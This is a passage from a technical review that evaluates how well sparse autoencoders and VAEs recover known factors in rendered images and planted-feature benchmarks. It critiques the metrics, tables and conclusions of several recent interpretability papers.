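A few weaknesses recur. In *From Core to Detail*, neither the four kinds of VAE nor the normalizing flow isolated orientation in dSprites. Baykal and colleagues changed one latent at a time, looked at the reconstructions, and found that both beta-VAE and their own model separated the factors less well on MPI3D than on Shapes3D.

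*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework* reports an MIG of 0.001 and a FactorVAE score of 0.23 on Shapes3D for a VQ-VAE, which builds its code from a learned list of vectors. Guessing among six factors would give a FactorVAE score of 0.17. Yet the VQ-VAE's DCI score was 0.42, not far below the 0.48 that *Diverse Dictionary Learning* reports for the FactorVAE model. If the VQ-VAE had a wide code, as such models usually do, its DCI score may have been inflated in the way Joshi and colleagues found when they mixed factors into many latents. The DCI score of an SAE with thousands of latents could be inflated for the same reason.

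### Benchmarks that include sparse autoencoders

Four searches of arXiv found no study that scores how well SAEs and VAEs recover known factors using the same images and metrics. Such a study may exist elsewhere, since the searches did not cover the wider web. The VAEase experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* compared SAEs with VAEs on the same data, but they counted active latents and did not match them to factors.

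The closest SAE counterpart to dSprites is the Soft Identifiability Benchmark, which Klotz and colleagues name as an existing test with known generative factors. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) introduced it, citing the impossibility theorem as a reason to doubt that an SAE's latents will match the concepts behind its data. The benchmark has 12 datasets of 2,000 images. Each image is a collage of four different objects, such as four kinds of gem, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. A pretrained vision model processes each collage, and the SAE learns from the model's pooled activations, which combine information from the whole image. An SAE does well if each kind of object has a latent that activates when the object is present.

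This task suits SAEs much better than dSprites does. Most objects are absent from any one image, so a code with one latent per object is sparse. With 20 objects, only four of the 20 latents would be active. Pooling may also help. If it averages the activations across the image, each object contributes roughly its own vector to the total, much as an SAE's decoder adds up vectors. The benchmark doesn't require the SAE to find continuous factors such as an object's size or position.

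The benchmark also sets the number of latents equal to the number of objects. With no spare latents, an SAE can hardly split an object across several latents or use one for a common pair of objects, which are two of the main problems with large dictionaries. Under these conditions, an SAE whose dictionary entries must stay close to averages of real data points identified the objects more accurately than the other methods on all 12 datasets. Klotz and colleagues add that the collages lack visual richness, which may limit how much we can learn from them about larger SAEs.

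*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also uses collages. It trains TopK, JumpReLU and ordinary ReLU SAEs on six vision models' activations for 2,000 collages. TopK identified the concepts best, so a later experiment with dictionaries of 100 to 2,000 latents used only TopK. Adding a VAE trained on the same activations to either benchmark would separate the effect of the training method from that of the vision model.

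### A sparse autoencoder attached to a VAE

*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, by Dip Roy, Rajiv Misra and Sanjay Kumar Singh, comes closer to a direct comparison because it trains both kinds of model on dSprites and Shapes3D. They first trained a VAE with 10 latents for 30 epochs, raising β from 0.1 to 1, so it was never a beta-VAE in the usual sense. They then added the two SAEs described earlier, one with 8,192 latents applied to a layer of the encoder and one with 20 latents applied to the VAE's latents. They trained the SAEs alone for 10 epochs, then trained everything together for 50 epochs while reducing k, the number of SAE latents allowed to be active, from 500 to 50. A second version replaced TopK with a gradually increasing L1 penalty.

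The table gives the results at the end of training, averaged over three seeds. A latent counts as dead if it is active on fewer than one image in 1,000. It counts as specialised if it has more than 0.5 units of mutual information with any factor.

| Dataset | Method | MIG | Dead latents | Specialised latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | TopK | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 34.4% | 1,188 |
| dSprites | L1 | 0.23 ± 0.25 | 41.7% | 479 |
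| Shapes3D | TopK | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 62.7% | 328 |
| Shapes3D | L1 | 0.17 ± 0.07 | 90.6% | 86 |

As k falls, more SAE latents die, yet MIG and the image reconstruction error stay about the same. Roy and colleagues call this a paradox and conclude that extreme sparsity makes interpretability collapse and that MIG does not detect the collapse.

A simpler explanation is that MIG appears to score the VAE's 10 latents, since the paper describes measuring disentanglement in the VAE's latent space and interpretability in the SAE. The decoder also rebuilds the image from those 10 latents, so dead latents in the attached SAE need not affect either number. MIG isn't very stable here anyway, since its standard deviation with the L1 penalty on dSprites is larger than its average.

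Two of the paper's tables disagree on the number of specialised latents for dSprites. One gives 1,188 at k = 50, as above. The other gives 1,188 at k = 500 and 328 at k = 50, and the 328 is identical to the figure for Shapes3D, including its standard deviation of 42. The first table is probably right, because the dSprites count started from about 1,188 when the researchers continued training at k = 50. If so, the paper has no reliable count for dSprites at k = 500, and so no evidence that specialised latents disappeared on that dataset as k fell. On Shapes3D, the count fell from 905 to 328.

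After another 100 epochs at k = 50, the number of specialised latents roughly halved on dSprites and rose by 82% on Shapes3D. A separate analysis, with dead-latent rates matching those of the longer runs, found 555 specialised latents for dSprites and 592 for Shapes3D. By this measure, results are no longer worse on Shapes3D, the more complicated dataset.

The threshold for specialisation also excludes many ideal latents. A latent that switches on for exactly one of the ten floor hues carries 0.47 bits about floor hue, so it fails the test. Only the 12 latents for scale and shape would pass in the 57-latent code for Shapes3D, and only nine would pass in the 113-latent code for dSprites. Even fewer would pass if the paper measures information in nats. A latent that mixes two factors can pass, however, because it needs to carry enough information about only one of them.

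Dead latents are a weakness of these SAEs, but they don't show that the SAEs lost any factors. Even with 90.6% dead, about 770 latents remain for the 57 factor values in Shapes3D. The definition of "dead" also includes some working latents. In dSprites, a latent for one shape at one position would be active on one image in 3,072, too few to count as live.

Roy and colleagues argue that the latents died despite measures to revive them. One measure, resetting inactive latents, applied only when more than half of the latents were dead. The final proportions of dead latents on dSprites were well below half, so the resets probably never happened there. The SAEs also had no auxiliary loss like the one Gao and colleagues used.

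The paper also attributes L1's larger number of dead latents to its sparser code, which it gives as more than 99% sparse, against 90% for TopK. But 90% is the reduction in k from 500 to 50. With 50 of 8,192 latents active, the TopK code is 99.4% sparse, about the same as the L1 code, so the difference in dead latents needs another explanation. Separating the effect of a smaller k from that of longer training would also require an SAE trained for just as long with k fixed at 500.

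The 20-latent SAE can't be used to answer the question either. The TopK version allows up to 50 active latents, so with only 20 latents, the limit never forced the code to be sparse. Roy and colleagues trained a VAE and an SAE on the same images with known factors, so they had almost everything they needed for a direct comparison. They could have scored the 8,192 SAE latents and the 10 VAE latents with DCI, for example, though the SAE would still have depended on what the VAE's encoder had learned.

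### Penalising connections or activations

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* tests two sparsity penalties in the same models. One is on the latents themselves, as in an SAE. The other is on the decoder's Jacobian, which encourages each latent to affect fewer pixels. Rhodes and Lee used this kind of Jacobian penalty in their 2021 model, JL1-VAE.

In the earlier example, separate latents control the brightness of the floor and of an object. If each changes four pixels at a rate of 1, the absolute rates add up to 8. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees makes each change all eight pixels at a rate of 0.71, which raises the total to 11.3. An L1 penalty on the Jacobian therefore favours the separate latents. The squared rates add up to 8 in both cases, so a penalty on squares would not favour either.

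The L1 penalty works less well for position in dSprites. Moving an upright square to the right changes only the pixels along its left and right edges, and moving it up changes only those along the top and bottom. If each side has length s, the total penalty for the two movements is 4s. Two diagonal movements would each change pixels along all four edges, and their total penalty would be 5.66s, so the penalty favours horizontal and vertical position. For a square turned by 45 degrees, it favours the diagonals instead. Because dSprites shows every shape at orientations all the way round the circle, these preferences almost cancel.

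*Diverse Dictionary Learning* leads to a similar conclusion. It shows that, under certain conditions, a model with the fewest possible connections separates the factors that affect both of any two groups of pixels from those that affect only one. Unlike the sparse VAE of Moran and colleagues, this doesn't require pixels that depend on a single factor. But the groups must differ in which factors affect them, and in dSprites, almost every pixel that is ever white depends on all five factors. Groups of pixels differ more in Shapes3D, where the floor and wall hues affect different regions. Even there, the model might not separate the object's shape from its scale, since both mainly change the pixels around the object's outline.

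The experiments used Shapes3D, Cars3D and MPI3D, with three seeds for each model. The table shows the results for FactorVAE.

| Dataset and score | No extra penalty | Penalty on latents | Penalty on Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | 0.833 ± 0.025 | 0.837 ± 0.069 | 0.871 ± 0.053 |
| Shapes3D, DCI | 0.484 ± 0.120 | 0.477 ± 0.152 | 0.575 ± 0.032 |
| Cars3D, FactorVAE score | 0.708 ± 0.026 | 0.501 ± 0.434 | 0.752 ± 0.040 |
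| Cars3D, DCI | 0.135 ± 0.030 | 0.113 ± 0.069 | 0.144 ± 0.053 |
| MPI3D, FactorVAE score | 0.599 ± 0.064 | 0.440 ± 0.065 | 0.639 ± 0.084 |
| MPI3D, DCI | 0.345 ± 0.047 | 0.325 ± 0.028 | 0.384 ± 0.031 |

The Jacobian penalty raised all six averages, though most of the gains are small compared with the differences between runs. The paper also tested the penalties on EncDiff, which uses a diffusion model, and DisCo, which uses a generative adversarial network. Across all three methods, the Jacobian penalty raised 16 of the 18 averages, while the penalty on latents raised only six. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain, but the 18 comparisons aren't independent, because both scores come from the same trained models.

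Some Jacobian penalties work better than others. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* compared its sparsity penalty with one that pushes the latents' effects towards orthogonality, using simulated data with three, four and five variables. The sparsity penalty gave an MCC of at least 0.80 each time, while the MCC for the orthogonality penalty fell from 0.73 with three variables to 0.51 with five. This fits the earlier argument that orthogonal directions need not be the true factors, and it is relevant to VAEs because a diagonal encoder also encourages orthogonal effects. A third penalty, on how much one latent changes the effect of another, did almost as well as the sparsity penalty.

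The penalty on latents was most clearly harmful on MPI3D, where it lowered the FactorVAE score from 0.60 to 0.44. The average fell further on Cars3D, from 0.71 to 0.50, but the standard deviation there is so large that one run probably failed completely. Two scores of 0.75 and one of zero would give almost exactly that average and standard deviation. A run could score zero if the penalty shrank every latent towards zero, because the version of the FactorVAE score that Locatello and colleagues use ignores latents with very little variance.

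A more general reason to expect this penalty to fail is that penalising activity works against a code with one latent per factor when every factor is always present. Moran and colleagues suggested this explanation for their own artificial data.

The version of FactorVAE with a penalty on latents is not an SAE, although *Diverse Dictionary Learning* connects its results to the limitations of SAEs. This model takes pixels as input, has a nonlinear decoder and, unlike most SAEs, doesn't have more dictionary entries than input dimensions. Under a sparsity penalty, an SAE can use a separate latent for each value of a factor. A VAE with only a few latents doesn't have enough to do this, so the penalty mostly shrinks or removes latents that it needs.

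## Results for sparse autoencoders where the true features were planted

An SAE may do badly on rendered images because the images lack the structure that SAEs assume. Data made from planted features always have that structure, so a failure on those data must have another cause.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

Conjecture's 2022 SAEs recovered almost all of 512 directions planted in 256 dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder task, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active on each input. They matched every SAE to the data by giving it 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. In one version of the task, each direction was active on one input in 160. In the other, the frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to about one in 316,000, because features in language models also vary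 widely in frequency.

| SAE type | Directions recovered, even frequencies | Directions recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

These failures were hard to detect from the reconstructions. With even frequencies, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance, although BatchTopK's dictionary had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. With uneven frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance.

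The uneven version partly explains how an SAE can miss most directions and still reconstruct well. The most common 9% of the directions account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The SAEs recovered mainly common directions, and the rare ones contribute so little to the variance that learning them would barely improve reconstruction.

This can't explain the failures with even frequencies, where every direction matters equally. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because it strictly limits how many latents can be active for each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. They also suspect that its lead is an artefact of the simple data, because on a real language model, TopK SAEs with partly random weights scored about as well as fully trained ones. But those scores don't measure whether an SAE has found the right directions,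 so they can't show whether the lead is an artefact.

Even a perfect dictionary would not have given accurate latents here. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 add noise of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to the encoder's measurement of any other feature. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then measure above 1, the average for a feature that is present. TopK's 99.9% therefore applies to its directions, and its latents probably still activated on many inputs where their features were absent.

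Language models have no planted features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much those scores depend on learning by training BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some weights fixed at random values. In the table, probing means predicting a concept from a single latent, and editing means changing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
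|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They conclude that the random versions match trained SAEs, but no single version matched them on every score. The version in the second row is also only partly random, because its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but after that rotation its similarity to the feature can reach 0.6. The SAE with fully random decoder directions is a better control. It did much worse at reconstruction and editing but nearly as well at probing, perhaps because some of its 73,728 latents matched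 concepts by chance.

### Features that depend on one another

The features that Korznikov and colleagues planted were active independently of each other. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of their 16,384 features into 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. They also added random correlations. On average, 34 features are active per input.

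The SAEs recommended for the benchmark have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a language model has more features than any SAE has latents. At most a quarter of the planted features can therefore have their own latents, but the F1 score compares each latent only with its best-matching feature, so it doesn't count features left without one. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, about 0.88, although their reconstructions were poor. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but activate more often when those features were absent.

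Logistic regression probes, which learn from labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, much as an SAE latent does. A one-layer encoder can therefore do better than the SAEs did, and the gap must come mainly from learning without labels, the shortage of latents, or both. The two averages cover slightly different features, though, because the probes were for the 4,096 most common ones, whereas an SAE's latents can match rarer features, and several latents can match the same one.

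Matching pursuit, a more elaborate encoder, didn't help recover the planted features. It chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It gave the best reconstructions but low F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between the features by putting them into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its latents matched the features less well. It seems to have reduced its error by using accidental overlaps between directions.

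The benchmark does not yet give a dependable ranking of SAE types. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on it and found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. They measured how close the nearest dictionary entry was to each planted direction. They used L0 values of 20 and 100, while the original experiments used 15 to 45. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, and they modified Matryoshka's training to revive dead latents. Any of these differences could have affected the ranking.

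### Separating a bad encoder from a bad dictionary

A latent can have the wrong value because the dictionary contains the wrong directions or because the encoder selects the wrong directions from a correct dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to separate these causes by replacing one part at a time. They planted between 50 and 10,000 features, each with a strength between 0 and 1 when active.

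The researchers first kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a good sparse code separately for each input. This barely improved the match between the latents and the planted features. When they gave FISTA the planted dictionary instead, the MCC (here the correlation between latents and true feature strengths) was at least 0.95 at every size. The inputs therefore contained enough information to recover the features, and the SAE's dictionary was the main obstacle.

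Another test used combinations of features that were missing from the training data. During training, one feature occurred only with half of the others, and the test paired it with the other half. With the planted dictionary, FISTA's MCC stayed at or above 0.83.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the problem is learning the dictionary, not inferring the codes. But an SAE learns its dictionary using its own encoder, so a poor encoder could have caused the poor dictionary, and replacing the encoder after training would not fix that. Their results with DL-FISTA, which uses FISTA during training as well, give some support to this explanation. With 100 features, 10 of them active, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. SAEs did not match it even with more data.

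DL-FISTA lost its advantage at larger sizes, and its MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. This matters less for rendered images, where a code with one latent per factor value has far fewer than 10,000 latents. DL-FISTA would be useful in any comparison of SAEs and VAEs on these datasets.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that an SAE can learn the wrong directions even without superposition. They planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average, and the first was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They started another SAE from the correct solution but gave it an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's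 direction. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative component of that direction.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose features A and B each have a strength of 1 and are active on 40% of inputs, but the SAE has no latent for A. If A is present on 60% of the inputs that contain B, it is present on 27% of the rest, so the best estimate of A's strength is 0.60 when B is present and 0.27 when it is absent. The SAE can produce both estimates by adding 0.27 of A's direction to its fixed offset, b_pre, and another 0.33 to the dictionary entry for B. If A is present on only 20% of the inputs that contain B, the amount added to B's entry is −0.33 instead, and if A and B are independent, it is zero.

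A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary. SAEs are usually compared by their reconstructions at the same L0, which would favour the wrong dictionary here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

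Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually came down to 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered. Korznikov and colleagues' results on SynthSAEBench fit this pattern, because all four SAE types came closer to the planted directions with an L0 of 100 than with 20, although the true average is 34.

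Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to detect mixing without labels. Dictionary entries that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions. In the 50-feature test, the average similarity between entries was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing also worked best at roughly that L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

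The factors in Shapes3D are independent, so an SAE whose L0 is too low would not lower its loss by adding part of a floor hue to the entry for a wall hue. It could still use one latent for each pair of hues, so independence removes only one of the causes of mixed factors.

### Different settings and different seeds

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply the lessons of VAE research to SAEs. The researchers noted that Locatello and colleagues had shown how much VAEs depend on training choices, and asked whether SAEs had the same weakness. They trained small language models on three artificial languages, consisting of matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. They knew the rules of each language but didn't choose how the models represented them. In this respect, the experiment is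 more like training an SAE on a host network for rendered images than like planting directions.

Some latents tracked properties of the languages, such as parts of speech or whether an expression needed exactly one more term. But the results depended heavily on the settings. The table shows how often a model still produced valid text when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations.

| Language | TopK, no normalisation | TopK, input and reconstruction normalised | L1, no normalisation |
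|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 49% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Arithmetic | 99.9% | 0% | 33% |
| English | 92% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

These figures average over several dictionary sizes and sparsity settings, so a few bad choices could have lowered them. They also measure reconstruction rather than whether latents match known properties. They are therefore good evidence that SAEs are sensitive to their settings, but only indirect evidence that SAEs share the VAE's difficulty in finding the right axes.

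Menon and colleagues also cite Träuble and colleagues (2021), who found that when the factors in a dataset are correlated, a perfectly disentangled VAE fits the data less well than one that mixes them. The experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* show a similar result for SAEs. When L0 was too low, the correct dictionary had a larger error than an incorrect one. Better training would not help in either case, because the wrong answer scores better on the objective itself.

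Locatello and colleagues found that some VAE runs separate the factors much better than others, depending on the random seed. But on SynthSAEBench, the scores of most SAE types barely changed across five seeds. SAE runs differ mainly in which features they learn.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) measured this disagreement on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, paired every sampled latent with its closest counterpart from another seed, and removed each latent's contribution in turn. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so chance does not explain the agreement.

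More training data might have increased the agreement. Li's SAEs learned from 4,000 photographs, which give roughly a million DINOv2 activation vectors. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's activations from different amounts of text and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that SAE's at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the dictionary has settled. The experiment varied the amount of data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the seed alone.

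Two SAEs can learn different features without either being wrong if there are more features than latents. If each had 4,096 latents and correctly learned a random quarter of 16,384 features, only about a quarter of their latents would match. In practice they would share more, because both would tend to learn the common features. An SAE for Shapes3D would have thousands of latents for only 57 factor values, so differences between runs would more likely mean that they had split or combined the values differently.

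Some of the disagreement may have the same cause as in VAEs. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that change from seed to seed tend to lie in small subspaces that stay the same. Different runs may therefore learn the same subspace but with different axes, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale.

### How rendered images compare with planted features

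Features would be much easier to recover from Shapes3D than from either large planted dataset if a host network gave every factor value its own direction. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery became reliable once the number of dimensions exceeded roughly 2k ln(n/k), for n features with k active. The table applies this rule to each dataset.

| | Korznikov and colleagues, uneven version | SynthSAEBench | Shapes3D, one direction per value |
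|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 | 16,384 | 57 |
| Active on an average input | 20 | 34 | 6 |
| Rarest feature | 1 in 316,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Dimensions needed by the rule | 203 | 420 | 27 |
| Dimensions available | 100 | 768 | depends on the host network |

The rule assumes random directions, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that failures on thousands of rare features don't predict failure on Shapes3D. The right L0 for Shapes3D would also be known in advance, which is never true of a language model. The SAEs that Roy and colleagues attached to a VAE allowed 50 active latents even at their sparsest, so their L0 may have been too high for a dataset with six factors.

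The planted datasets contain only straight directions, but the host network might represent hue as a circle or scale as a curve. Success on the planted data would not show that an SAE can handle those shapes. None of these experiments trained a VAE on the planted data, so they also do not show whether an SAE would beat a beta-VAE. A beta-VAE with 10 latents could not give each of 3,200 features its own latent, but a planted dataset with only a handful of features would allow a fair test of both methods.

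## Whether a latent that matches a factor is interpretable

The scores described so far measure whether a latent's value varies with a factor. Calling the latent interpretable often also implies that changing it changes only that factor, and that a person who inspects it can say what it means.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Reizinger and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise shapes in dSprites also encode position, which doesn't help them recognise a shape. An SAE latent for such a network might match horizontal position perfectly, and a person might describe it correctly, yet removing it might not change any of the network's answers. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) therefore looks for associations first, tests causal effects only for the latents that pass, and evaluates each effect relative to a particular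 task.

### Changing one latent of a VAE

Researchers usually inspect a VAE with a latent traversal. They encode an image, change one latent in steps while keeping the others fixed, and decode each result. Values from −3 to 3 cover nearly all of a standard normal prior. If the latent controls only floor hue, the images show the same scene with different floor colors. If the latent mixes horizontal and vertical position equally, the object moves diagonally.

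*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* shows traversals of a beta-VAE and a plain VAE on Shapes3D. The beta-VAE has separate latents for the three hues, scale and orientation, though the paper doesn't mention one for shape. In the plain VAE, several factors change within a single row. The reported DCI disentanglement scores, 0.81 for the beta-VAE and 0.67 for the plain VAE, fit the pictures. However, they are averages over three training runs, not scores for the two models shown.

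The paper also measures each latent's causal effect strength (CES), using the decoder D:

CES_i = average over images of ‖D(z) − D(z with latent i changed)‖².

| Dataset | DCI, plain VAE | DCI, beta-VAE | CES, plain VAE | CES, beta-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.10 | 0.31 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Shapes3D | 0.67 | 0.81 | 22.8 | 18.8 |

Across the VAE types with continuous latents, models that score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other, with correlations of −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on Shapes3D. The paper calls this a trade-off and concludes that it holds on all five of its datasets, but the evidence supports this only on these two. Dead latents made the DCI scores for MPI3D unusable, and the correlations for SmallNORB and CelebA (photographs of faces) were positive and not significant. The dSprites result also depends heavily on beta-VAE, since the correlation among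 the other four types is only −0.42.

CES measures only the size of a change, so a lower CES doesn't mean that a latent controls its factor less selectively. Suppose one latent controls the floor's brightness and another controls the object's, and changing each by one unit produces squared changes of 16 and 4 in the image. Their average CES is 10. If the two latents are rotated by 45 degrees, each changes both the floor and the object, but each has a CES of 10, so the average is the same.

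The KL penalty can also lower CES without changing how the latents divide up the factors, since a latent that carries less information usually has less effect on the image. All ten latents remained active on both datasets by the paper's own threshold, which conflicts with its explanation that beta-VAE switches some latents off completely.

A second measure, specificity, is higher when a latent's effect is concentrated in fewer pixels, but this doesn't mean that the latent affects only one factor. In Shapes3D images, a latent that mixes the object's hue with its shape changes fewer pixels than a latent for floor hue. A more direct test would be to train a predictor for each factor on the original images, apply it to the traversals, and measure how much each factor changes.

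### Can people use the latents?

A person may think they understand a traversal and still be unable to use the latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) tests this by asking people to adjust a model's latents until its output matches a target image. A person can correct one coordinate at a time when horizontal and vertical position have separate latents, but with the rotated code they have to move both latents together to change one coordinate without disturbing the other.

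On two synthetic datasets, the task clearly distinguished a model whose latents were the true factors from an ordinary autoencoder, on measures including how many people finished, how difficult they found it, and how large their errors were. People also felt they understood the true factors much better than the autoencoder's latents. Performance on tasks that involved only one latent at a time was much less clearly related to disentanglement.

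This is good evidence that separating the factors helps people, at least when the separation is perfect. A beta-VAE rarely separates them perfectly, but it has few enough latents for a person to try the same task. Nobody could adjust thousands of SAE latents by hand, so researchers would have to select a small group of them before running a comparable test.

### Steering text concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested whether SAE latents that match concepts in text can also control them. The SAEs had scored well on DCI disentanglement, so steering a latent should have affected only its own concept. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, the researchers took the latent most correlated with it and set it to five times its maximum activation. They then used probes on the language model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of each concept value changed.

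Their selectivity score is

|change in the target| / sum of |changes in the values of the other concepts|.

A score of 1 means that the target changed as much as all the unrelated values combined. Average scores for ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs and a third type of SAE trained on differences between pairs of sentences ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across two language models and two levels of correlation between concepts in the training data. The best individual latents scored up to 1.29.

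These averages look worse than they are, because each target has seven to nine unrelated values. A score of 0.25 means the target changed roughly twice as much as the average unrelated value, and a score of 0.84 means about seven times as much. Steering therefore favoured the target, but its side effects were much larger than the researchers had expected from the disentanglement scores. They had predicted instead that steering one latent would barely affect the target, because each concept was spread over many latents.

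Interference between latents is unlikely to explain this, because when Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Effects can add up perfectly without being selective. If one latent raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3, steering both raises sentiment by 2.5 and tense by 4, even though each latent affects both concepts.

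The latents that detect a concept in the input may also be different from the ones that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues cite a study by Arad and colleagues that found almost no overlap between the two groups. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example showing that a stronger association with a behaviour need not mean a larger effect on it.

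The intervention used five times a latent's maximum, which is far outside its normal range, and a smaller change might have had fewer side effects. The sentences also came from a simple grammar with only four categorical concepts, so the experiment provides little evidence about continuous factors such as size or position.

### What the 77% figure counts

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reports a more extreme failure. According to the abstract, in a poor SAE up to 77% of the features that passed a standard recovery test were "causally inert", compared with 9% in a good one. The body of the paper doesn't support the 77% figure as stated.

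The experiment used a small network that compresses 32 planted features into eight dimensions. Each feature is present in 5% of inputs, and the network represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent whose dictionary direction was most similar. A feature passed the recovery test if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90, ignoring its sign. Bal then presented each feature alone, set the matched latent to zero, and checked whether the network's output changed.

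The poor SAE had k = 13, although only about one of the 22 features is present on an average input. For 17 of the 22 features (77%), the matched latent never activated in 500 samples, so setting it to zero had no effect. But only one of those 17 features had passed the recovery test. The other 16 had poor matches, so it isn't surprising that their latents never activated.

Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results repeatable:

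| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Poor SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Features that passed the recovery test | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Passed, but the latent never activated | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

The 17% is a better estimate than the 77%, though both come from a single small network. The poor SAE's recovery rate also changed between the two experiments, from an average of 11% (with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across three seeds) to 82% after retraining. Bal attributes the changed counts to the new computing settings, but such a large difference suggests that the original result was fragile.

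All five inert matches in the table have the same cause. The small network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along the same line. For one such pair, one SAE latent activated whenever the first feature was present. The test ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, so it also matched this latent to the second feature, with a similarity of 0.9997. But an SAE latent cannot be negative, so this one never activated for the second feature. Keeping the sign would have prevented this false match. Other latents may well represent the second feature, since SAEs with k = 4 reconstructed the activations quite accurately, but the test considered only the closest match.

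When Bal forced these latents to take negative values, the matching feature changed 143 to 310 times as much as the other features did on average, so "inert" is also too strong a word for them. The decoder direction can control the feature even though the encoder never uses it for that purpose. Steering with the latent may therefore work, even though monitoring it will miss the feature.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, using a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the latent for one of them never activated, leaving too few for a useful estimate.

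The result is a good reason not to rely on decoder directions alone. It applies to the version of MCC that compares directions, but not to scores such as DCI and MIG, which use the latents' values. The weakness of those scores is that they ignore what the decoder does with a latent.

### Testing attributes in photographs

No one has a complete list of the factors behind ordinary photographs, so researchers test SAEs against whatever people have labelled. Klotz and colleagues used labels for attributes of birds and for objects in everyday scenes. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the outputs of the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. They matched each label to a group of up to three latents and predicted that the label applied if any latent in the group was active. Groups matched the labels better than single latents did, as one would expect if SAEs split attributes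 across several latents.

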